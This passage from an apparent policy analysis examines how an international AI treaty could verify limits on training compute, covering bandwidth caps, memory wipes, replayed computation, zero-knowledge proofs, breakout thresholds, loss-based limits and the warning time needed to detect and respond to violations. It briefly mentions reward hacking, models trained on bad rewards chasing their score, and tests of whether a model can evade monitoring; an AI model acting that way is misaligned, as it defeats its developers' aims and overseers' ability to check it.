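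#### Limits on connections

Removing the fast network alone would probably not slow training much, because the other network is only about four times slower, according to a rough guess in the assessment. The assessment therefore adds a cap of 10 megabytes per second on each rack, which in its view would leave enough room for ordinary text inference. At that rate, sending a full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights would take more than a day, while computing them takes seconds.

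The obvious response is to exchange updates rarely and compress them heavily during training. In the assessment, figures scaled up from a published model trained this way imply that five minutes of computing would require about 50 minutes of sending updates. This would slow training roughly tenfold, which is a hundred times short of the target.

The tenfold estimate is very uncertain in both directions. The published model had 72 billion weights and its developers split the work among 20 groups of chips, while a leading model would need thousands. Nobody compared it with the same model trained conventionally, so the method may also have reduced its quality. On the other hand, researchers have so far put little effort into training over very slow connections, and a treaty would give governments a strong reason to start. Services that take in or generate video also need much more traffic than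 text services, which might force inspectors to raise the cap.

#### Memory wipes

A rack that rarely communicates has to store its progress between exchanges. Inspectors could erase that progress by regularly wiping the rack's memory and letting the operator reload only approved material. According to the assessment, this should work well combined with bandwidth limits, because a rack could then build up only as much new information as had passed through the slow connection since the last wipe.

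The wipes would help only if they came more often than once a day, because a complete update can be sent in roughly a day. But in an initial test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Most of the difficulty came from permanent storage. A contributor to Plan A suggested in reply that operators keep this storage outside the racks, which might shorten a wipe to about 43 minutes. That would be short enough to be useful, but it would still noticeably interrupt a busy service.

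#### Replaying a sample of the work

Inspectors could also record all traffic entering and leaving the racks, then rerun a random sample of the calculations to check that the outputs match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system, which would trace each pass through a model to the hardware that ran it and when it ran. The system could check that a data centre runs only approved models, which would also help with the rollout problem.

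Random sampling reduces the computing that inspectors need. In the assessment's example, the replay machines have 1% of the data centre's computing and use ten times as much per calculation, so they can check one calculation in 1,000. A cheater could expect to get away with only about 1,000 illicit calculations before inspectors caught one. If each has to be small, they don't add up to a serious training run.

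The harder problem is who owns the replay machines. If the inspectors own them, they can see exactly which program ran, but the machines might leak the host's secrets. Physical isolation might limit leaks to about a kilobit per second, so stealing a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years. But a description of an algorithmic trick might fit in a few pages, which would leak quickly. If the host owns the machines, its secrets are safer, but the inspectors can't read the code and would have to rely on limits on how much data and computing each output may require. One of the researchers who proposed such limits says a large training run would exceed them by a factor of a million or more.

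Replay also requires the second calculation to match the first exactly. AI chips do many sums in parallel and round the results, so changing the order of the sums can change the answer. Existing software can fix the order, with an overhead that the AI company Thinking Machines puts at about 5%. A critic of the system overview argues that keeping a fleet's software exactly reproducible through every update would be far harder than demonstrating reproducibility for one model. The task looks more manageable for a fleet that runs a short list of approved models, but it would still limit how quickly operators could improve their software.

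#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that someone carried out a particular calculation, without revealing the secrets in it. It would give inspectors much of what replay gives them, without the leaks. The objection has always been that the proofs take too much computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that one existing system takes close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model.

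In the assessment's small experiments, a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. The assessment suggests this might still be practical, because a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing could prove one token in a billion, chosen at random afterwards. A cheater might then smuggle out information in about a billion tokens before inspectors caught one. The assessment first put the total at a few gigabytes, then corrected it to tens of terabytes, because each false step could carry much more than a single word. That is equivalent to dozens of full updates of a trillion-weight model.

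Such proofs have since come to take far less chip time. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it takes 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary inference and that a single H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. At 94 times, the same 0.1% reserve would prove about one token in 94,000. By the assessment's method, the amount of data a cheater could expect to smuggle out would drop from tens of terabytes to a few gigabytes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

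FlashProve is still some way from being usable in a treaty. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than real conversations contain, and works only on models that use a fraction of their weights for each token. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its words in the same way. If the data centre runs the usual version, small differences between the two could be used to hide messages amounting to about a tenth of the information in the text, according to the assessment's estimate.

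A rival system, *Sable* (2026), does not yet hide the weights and would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 proofs. It is still suitable for openly published models, which may be enough for a treaty whose approved models are public.

#### Measuring power

Inspectors might prefer to read a power meter, which is cheap and reveals no code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption could reliably distinguish training from inference if a state were determined to disguise it. The assessment's author asked an AI model to train a small network so that its power draw traced the outline of a reclining man, and the outline was recognisable. A state could presumably shape its power draw in a similar way to make training look like inference.

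### Choosing a weight

None of these methods yet justifies the factor of 1/1,000 that the assessment aims for. A rough estimate is that bandwidth limits alone would slow training tenfold. Adding wipes, replay or proofs should improve on that, but nobody has tested the combination on a large data centre against people trying to defeat it. The slowdowns may not simply multiply, since one trick could defeat two measures at once. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools are ready.

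The choice of weight matters a great deal for a large fleet. The table applies the formula to 10 million H100e of inference chips, with the same threshold of 3.5×10^25 FLOP.

| Slowdown of training | Use weight | Counted capacity | Time to reach the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 10 million H100e | about 2.4 hours |
| 10-fold | 1/10 | 1 million H100e | about 1 day |
| 1,000-fold | 1/1,000 | 10,000 H100e | about 100 days |

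The cautious course would be to start with a weight near 1/10 and lower it only as tests justified. A state with 10 million inference chips would then fail any reasonable breakout limit and have to switch most of them off. Negotiators would be under heavy pressure to accept a lower weight before the evidence supported it.

### How long a weight lasts

A use weight applies only while the restriction on use is in place. In a covert breakout, the state has to keep the restrictions, or at least appear to, so the low weight is appropriate. In an overt breakout, it expels the inspectors, reconnects the racks and stops the wipes, and all 10 million chips return to a weight of 1. The 2.4-hour figure is an underestimate because no real training run could use that many chips efficiently, but restoring the network would still take up almost all of the breakout time.

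That time depends on how the parties impose the restriction. An operator could lift a software cap on bandwidth within minutes. Replacing cables and switches that inspectors had shipped abroad would take much longer, unless the state had secretly kept spares. Replay and proofs add no delay once the inspectors have gone, because they detect forbidden work without making the chips worse at it. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can do only inference, which would keep a low weight even after a state left the treaty. For chips already in use, the parties would have to estimate the reconnection time as well as the weight.

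## Choosing the breakout threshold

To calculate breakout time from a fleet's training capacity, the parties first have to decide how much training would be dangerous. The negotiators with Iran could start from a settled figure of 5,000 SWU, but the parties to an AI treaty would have to pick a breakout threshold knowing it might be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Run limits and breakout thresholds

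The numbers in existing treaty drafts are mostly run limits, which cap the compute that lawful developers may use in a run. A breakout threshold concerns a state that cheats, so it should be set at the lowest amount of compute that might plausibly produce a dangerous system. The run limit should be well below that, so that a developer who crosses it has broken the treaty but hasn't yet built anything that threatens other states.

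The gap can be very wide. A state whose fleet needed 180 days to do 10^28 FLOP would pass a run limit of 10^24 in about 26 minutes. That would be a definite violation, and other governments would have nearly all of the 180 days to find it and respond.

Using the run limit of 10^24 FLOP as the breakout threshold, with 180 days of warning time, would leave each state only about 160 H100e, or some $5 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues name no breakout threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but their reasons for its run limits are useful because anyone choosing a breakout threshold faces the same uncertainty.

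### MIRI's numbers and the reasons for them

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and it requires approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 upwards. A single H100e would take more than nine months to reach 10^22, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach that threshold by accident. People may keep using models that existed before the agreement, even those that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers may also keep adapting these models within the post-training limit, because the draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training. The draft also allows for exceptions covering safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

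MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take, or even an AI that could do AI research unaided. Ideally, the limit would allow the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Setting it too low wastes a great deal of value, while setting it too high could be disastrous. The paper compares the choice to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

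MIRI also thinks that current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The team expected a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with the same 10^24 FLOP.

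The limit is lower than what leading developers use, but not drastically lower. MIRI estimates that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are openly downloadable reasoning models from 2025 that MIRI describes as near the frontier. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars and use a fifth to a quarter of the compute used for either model. With newer algorithms, a company might match them within the limit.

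MIRI calls its choice a "gamble", and it involves two bets. The first is that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that nobody could train one with less than 10^22 FLOP, even using secretly invented methods. Inspectors would check that larger runs used only approved methods, but nobody would monitor runs below 10^22, so a developer could try new methods there.

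The post-training limit may be the riskier of the two limits, even though it is ten times lower, because 10^23 FLOP of post-training can build on the strongest existing model, while a new model starts from nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they don't estimate how much post-training that would take. If it took less than 10^23 FLOP, the draft would allow the most direct route to the system it is meant to prevent.

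A very low limit is also hard to enforce. MIRI notes that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, but gave this consideration little weight. A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP, about a day's work for one H100 at full speed, might be enough for superintelligence. The commenter argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, and that any plan should avoid depending on one. This seems right, so compute limits are worth having only if the dangerous amount of compute is large enough for someone to notice.

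Another reader pointed out that the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the levels at which current laws start to apply, 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California, and suggested that lawmakers had chosen those levels for political feasibility rather than safety. A member of the MIRI team agreed. The comparison is loose, since those laws don't ban anything, but a government that has just told its companies that scrutiny begins at 10^25 would find it hard to defend a ban at 10^24.

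### Other ways to anchor the number

Negotiators could start instead from the largest existing models, because these have not caused a catastrophe. That approach relies on experience rather than a forecast, but few people outside the companies know how much compute those models took. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Negotiators who had relied on outside estimates might have set a limit well above the real frontier while believing they had frozen it.

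Existing models also show only that a certain amount of compute was survivable with the methods of the time. That may be enough to set a run limit, but it gives at best a lower bound for a breakout threshold, because it doesn't show how much more compute a state could use before its system became dangerous.

Scaling laws look more promising, because companies already use them to forecast how a large model will turn out from a series of small training runs. They forecast the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Negotiators would still have to estimate how dangerous a model with a given loss would be. MIRI mentions two possible ways to do this. One is Barnett and Besiroglu's idea of "indistinguishability", which roughly means estimating how low the loss must be before a judge can't tell the model's writing from a person's. The other is to link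 loss to benchmark scores, but then the benchmark has to reflect what the model can do in the real world, which is notoriously hard to ensure. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and at present both are improving quickly.

OpenAI's results suggest that it is hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the figures in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss on the company's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, to about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As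 Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would come at which loss. A negotiator who could forecast the loss of a 10^28 FLOP run to two decimal places would therefore still not know what the model could do.

Earlier treaty proposals don't settle the matter either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals to regulate models above 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, one of which would also ban all models above 2.5×10^25. The paper proposes no number of its own and would let governments' AI safety institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Developers above the threshold would face audits, and governments would have to pause a model's development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Setting such a threshold too low puts some harmless models through an unnecessary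 audit, whereas a state loses much of its chip fleet if a breakout threshold is too low.

Most drafts let a conference or a technical body make later changes. Miotti would let an international agency adjust the limits, and lift the moratorium if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as guesses and suggest that the final ones might stay out of the treaty text. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Scholefield and colleagues cite some researchers who would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

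A technical body could change a run limit that often, because developers would only have to change their plans. Lowering a breakout threshold tenfold is much harder, since a state already at its cap would have to give up nine-tenths of its training capacity. That state would have a strong reason to dispute the evidence, and if it were the United States or China, it could veto the change under MIRI's draft. States are therefore unlikely to lower the first breakout threshold, which is a good reason to start low and raise it later.

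### Working from a probability

The parties could also state how uncertain they are and then decide how much risk to accept. As an illustration (the figures come from none of the proposals), suppose they agree that the dangerous amount of compute has a median of 10^30 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The exponent then follows a bell curve centred on 30:

chance that danger lies below 10^x FLOP = Φ((x − 30) ÷ 1)

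Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the 1 is the standard deviation. A threshold of 10^29 FLOP is one standard deviation below the median, so it leaves a 16% chance that a smaller amount would already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^28 is two standard deviations below and leaves a 2.3% chance, or about one in 44. The parties would choose 10^28 if they could accept that risk.

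For a catastrophe to happen, a state would also have to break out and then reach the dangerous amount before anyone stopped it, so the 2.3% is not the chance of a catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the two inputs. The table gives the threshold that leaves a 2.3% chance under different assumptions.

| Median estimate of the dangerous amount | Standard deviation | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
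| 10^30 FLOP | 1 order of magnitude | 10^28 FLOP |
| 10^30 FLOP | 2 orders of magnitude | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^30 FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1 order of magnitude | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2 orders of magnitude | 10^24 FLOP |

The chance that danger lies below MIRI's 10^24 limit depends heavily on the standard deviation assumed. With the first row's standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance is about one in a billion, and the limit looks extremely cautious. With the same median and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, it is 2.3%. The larger standard deviation better fits MIRI's position that nobody knows where danger begins.

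The median, 10^30 FLOP, is also open to challenge. It is more than 10,000 times the compute used to train most of the 2026 Claude models. Anyone who agrees with Larsen and colleagues that existing models may need only more post-training should start from a much lower figure.

Even a minority view can largely determine the threshold. Suppose the parties give 90% weight to the first row's assumptions and 10% to a pessimist who puts the median at 10^26 FLOP, again with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The chance that danger lies below 10^28 FLOP rises from 2.3% to about 12%. To bring it back to 2.3%, the parties would have to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 500, to just under 2×10^25 FLOP. Almost all the remaining risk would come from the possibility that the pessimist is right, so further research on the majority's estimate would hardly change the threshold.

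There is also no obvious level of acceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues mention that American nuclear regulators aim to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. If the parties accepted a one in 10,000 chance that danger lay below the threshold, the first row's assumptions would give about 2×10^26 FLOP. That figure would be falsely precise, because so far from the median it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and nobody has evidence about that. The calculation is more useful for getting negotiators to state where they disagree. Two governments that want 10^26 and 10^28 might discover that they share a median and differ only in how confident they are in it.

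### What a low threshold costs

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. If slowing down became necessary, they would define thresholds by the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. A compute ceiling could stop useful models long before they came near that point.

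Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for clear evidence is dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes much more intrusive measures. They add that even a 10% chance of human extinction far exceeds the risks that governments accept from technologies such as nuclear power. Existing models would remain available in the meantime. MIRI also distinguishes its aim from protecting jobs, which might lead someone to object to any improvement on today's AI. The team hopes that unacceptable danger begins somewhere above today's best models, and sets the threshold below them only because it can't tell how far above them the danger begins.

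The reply's strongest point is that the parties can raise a limit that proves too low, but may not get the chance to correct one that is too high. However, the fog comparison leaves out what is lost by slowing down. Getting new medicines ten years late would be a real loss, and a person who puts the risk of extinction at well under 10% could reasonably accept a higher limit than MIRI does.

Continued access to existing models may preserve much of AI's benefit. A column in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and economic growth even if work on stronger models stopped today, but that this would take more data centres. A run limit would allow them because it restricts only training, whereas a low breakout threshold would rule them out unless inspectors could keep the chips on inference reliably enough to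 justify a low use weight. Much of the burden of a breakout limit would therefore fall on the use of existing AI, which MIRI wants to protect.

### Limiting the model's loss

A different approach is to measure the model and leave its compute alone. In the essay that published OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on perplexity, together with other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

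log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The published figures are log-perplexities. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

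On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea and suggested that the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company disclosed that it had suspended work on its strongest models in September to deal with safety and security, and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

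A limit on loss is attractive for a treaty because it stops a model at the same point even when better algorithms allow more capable models within a given FLOP limit. For this reason, an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, quoted by thezvi, thought perplexity was a better basis for a limit than compute alone.

OpenAI also sets out the drawbacks. Companies train on different data and use different test sets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. As models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will mean larger jumps in ability, so a limit that looks only slightly too lenient could be much too lenient.

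Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but an inadequate basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

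| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. A limit on pre-training loss would have done little to slow that acceleration.

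Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers further towards reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what its developers wanted, so the limit might make models less safe. IT之家 lists several alternatives from Kaplan's reply, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These seem better suited to companies that let auditors in than to rival governments. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing only the prompts can significantly change a model's test results, so a government that disliked a result could easily dispute it.

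Larsen and colleagues took a more favourable view two days before Kaplan's reply. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, but they worry about cheating. In their example, a company trains a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms while the limit holds, so any company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and others could improve it later.

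A loss limit could replace a run limit, but it can't replace a breakout threshold, because a state that has expelled the inspectors won't hand over its model for testing. But it could help the parties choose a breakout threshold. Suppose they banned models with a log-perplexity below 0.7 on a shared test set. Scaling laws predict loss well, so developers could estimate how much compute the best known methods would need to reach 0.7, and the parties could use that amount as the threshold. They would still be guessing which loss is dangerous, and would have to lower the threshold to allow for what post-training can add. They would also need AI companies to share the scaling data behind these estimates, which would help those companies' competitors.

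## How much warning time a treaty needs

The earlier examples assumed a warning time, usually 180 days. Warning time has four parts: detection, agreement that a violation occurred, a decision and a response. Detection takes longer when a state hides its work well or others aren't watching closely. How long agreement takes depends on how clear the evidence is and who has to accept it. A decision might take an afternoon if governments have settled the consequences in advance, and months if they haven't. The response time is the hardest to estimate because some responses never stop the chips.

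### How long a violation can stay hidden

Suppose that other states have the same chance, p, of discovering a violation in any given month. Then:

chance that it is still hidden after n months = (1 − p)^n

If p, the monthly chance of detection, is 20%, a violation has a 26% chance (0.8^6) of going undetected for six months. The average wait for discovery is five months, but about a third of violations would last longer than that. To be 95% sure of catching a violation, the parties would have to allow about 14 months. The required time grows quickly as p falls.

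| Monthly chance of discovery | Chance of staying hidden for six months | Time needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 5% | 6 months |
| 20% | 26% | 14 months |
| 10% | 53% | 29 months |
| 5% | 74% | 59 months |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes the same chance of discovery every month. A site that has stayed hidden for a year is probably well hidden, so it is less likely to be found in the next month. Suppose the state is equally likely to have hidden its site well, with a 5% monthly chance of discovery, or badly, with a 35% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance that the site remains hidden after 14 months is about a quarter, instead of 4%. Reaching a 95% chance of having discovered it takes almost four years.

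A small hidden fleet takes longer to reach the threshold, which leaves more time to discover it. The 1,000 hidden H100e in the earlier example would need 1,000 days, or about 33 months. If the chance of discovery is 20% a month, the chance of staying hidden that long is below one in 1,000, while at 5% a month it is 18%. Discovery must also leave time for the remaining stages. If those took six months, the fleet would have to be found in the first 27 months, and at 5% a month the state's chance of avoiding that would rise to 25%.

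### What raises the chance, and what it exposes

Independent sources of evidence combine by the same arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month inspections have a 10% chance of exposing a violation, satellites 5% and whistleblowers 7%. The combined monthly chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.93, or about 20%. Without whistleblowers, it falls to 14.5%, and reaching a 95% chance of detection takes 20 months instead of 14.

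Of the ways to verify a treaty, satellite monitoring exposes the fewest of the monitored state's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the term "unilateral verification" for methods like this, which don't need the other state's cooperation. Satellites and spies can reveal broadly how a state is investing in computing and power, so they might find a large undeclared data centre, but they are of little use for checking what the chips in a declared one are computing.

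Checking the calculations requires the inspected state to cooperate and reveal secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same data centre may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military.

Whistleblowers could point to a site that inspectors would never have thought to visit. But a government that protects them has to let people in sensitive jobs speak privately to outsiders. Anyone who knows about a secret training run probably knows other secrets, and the government has no way to permit only the disclosures that the treaty needs.

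Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements. They propose installing single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that would process the evidence and release only the result. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

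The five years of effort have hardly begun. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends a public-private consortium, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. A deal might be reached before that work is finished. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into an emergency agreement. He told Shapira in the interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped. The first version of a treaty would therefore probably have a low monthly chance of detecting violations and need the longest warning time.

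### Why better monitoring can start new disputes

Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, draws a warning from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but also opportunities for espionage. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

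Daley argues that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Each new way to check compliance may expose valuable information. If the parties restrict it to protect secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more monitoring. Better analysis software makes violations easier to spot, but it also extracts more information from harmless data. A series of summary reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what its rival could infer from the same stored data with better software in ten years.

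His remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined government.

Daley considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. A breakout limit is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because the parties would have to measure how quickly each state could mobilise its computing. Daley lists that speed among the secrets that monitoring might reveal.

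More sensitive monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 data centres, and each has a 0.5% chance per month of producing an innocent anomaly. The inspectors would have about five anomalies to investigate every month. If each took 24 days to resolve, about four would be open at any time, and a real violation would at first look the same as these.

### The JCPOA's deadlines

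The JCPOA put time limits on most of the steps between a suspicion and a penalty. The access rules are in the agreement itself, and the rules for restoring sanctions are in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), to which the agreement is annexed. The Joint Commission in the table consisted of Iran, the six powers and the European Union.

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The IAEA explains its concerns about an undeclared site and asks Iran to respond | no deadline |
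| The IAEA requests access, and the two try to agree on access or an alternative | 14 days |
| The Joint Commission advises on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight | 7 days |
| Iran carries it out | 3 days |
| If a party complains of a breach, the Joint Commission tries to settle it | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both consider it | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
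| The Security Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days |

The first 24 days of deadlines cover access. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* estimated that the whole access process could take 24 to 54 days. If Iran had refused access throughout and the other parties had gone through every step, sanctions would have returned after 89 days, not counting the first exchange of questions or any extensions the parties agreed to.

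The last step reversed the usual effect of a veto. The Council would vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if none passed within 30 days, the old sanctions would return automatically. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The voting rule on access had a similar purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains that Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision without the support of a Western member.

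The rules for starting the access procedure were weaker. Only the IAEA could start it, according to an article from INSS, an Israeli security institute, so a government with its own intelligence about a secret site first had to convince the agency.

These rules would be hard to copy in a treaty between the United States and China. Under the JCPOA, seven governments and the EU judged one country's compliance, and five of those eight members were Western. In a treaty with only two parties, neither can outvote the other. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives each of them a veto, and if that veto covered findings of a violation, the accused state could stop the process at the agreement stage. An automatic penalty that either side could trigger would avoid this, but it would also let either side end the treaty on weak evidence.

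An AI treaty would also need faster access than 24 days. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can look for afterwards, but a training run leaves very little evidence once the owner has removed the machines. A thousand H100s fit into about 125 ordinary servers, which a state could take away in a few lorries. Access within a day or two would make removing them harder, though it would also give the host less time to protect lawful secrets.

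Deadlines don't help if the people who see the evidence explain it away. Plan A describes several ways its own proposal could fail. In these scenarios, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials approve a risky system because they want it to succeed.

### What a response can achieve

Suppose a state openly starts a forbidden run on its declared chips. If other states need two weeks to notice, 35 days to go through a JCPOA-style dispute process and 30 more to vote, they have used 79 of the 180 days, leaving about 100 for the response to work. Detecting a hidden site with a 20% monthly chance of discovery takes 14 months at 95% confidence. Adding the full 89 days of procedure and the same 100 days for a response gives a warning time of about 20 months. A 180-day warning time therefore suits only open violations.

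Sanctions would be a poor use of those 100 days. They hurt an economy gradually, and a state that already has its chips can keep training while they take effect. Under Resolution 2231, restored sanctions would not have applied to contracts signed before they returned. Cutting off the supply of new chips would also let the state keep training on the chips it has, although it would keep the breakout from speeding up.

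Sabotage acts faster. It could range from a cyberattack that spoils the training run to an air strike on the data centre, and a state that expects it might not start the run. But attacking another nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and the attacker has to know where they all are. The other parties could also resume AI development without anyone's permission. The threat of this might deter a state that only wanted to get ahead, but carrying it out would end the treaty and restart the race it was meant to prevent.

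Governments can shorten the decision by agreeing beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, as the parties do in Daley's example agreement. But punishing a small covert violation could turn it into an open breakout with the whole declared fleet. Iran declared in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, and the Security Council recorded this in the same resolution that set up that penalty.

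### When a state leaves openly

An announced withdrawal takes almost no time to detect, and nobody disputes that it has happened, so the warning time needed shrinks to the time it takes to decide and respond. The breakout time also shrinks, because the low use weights assigned to inference chips no longer apply.

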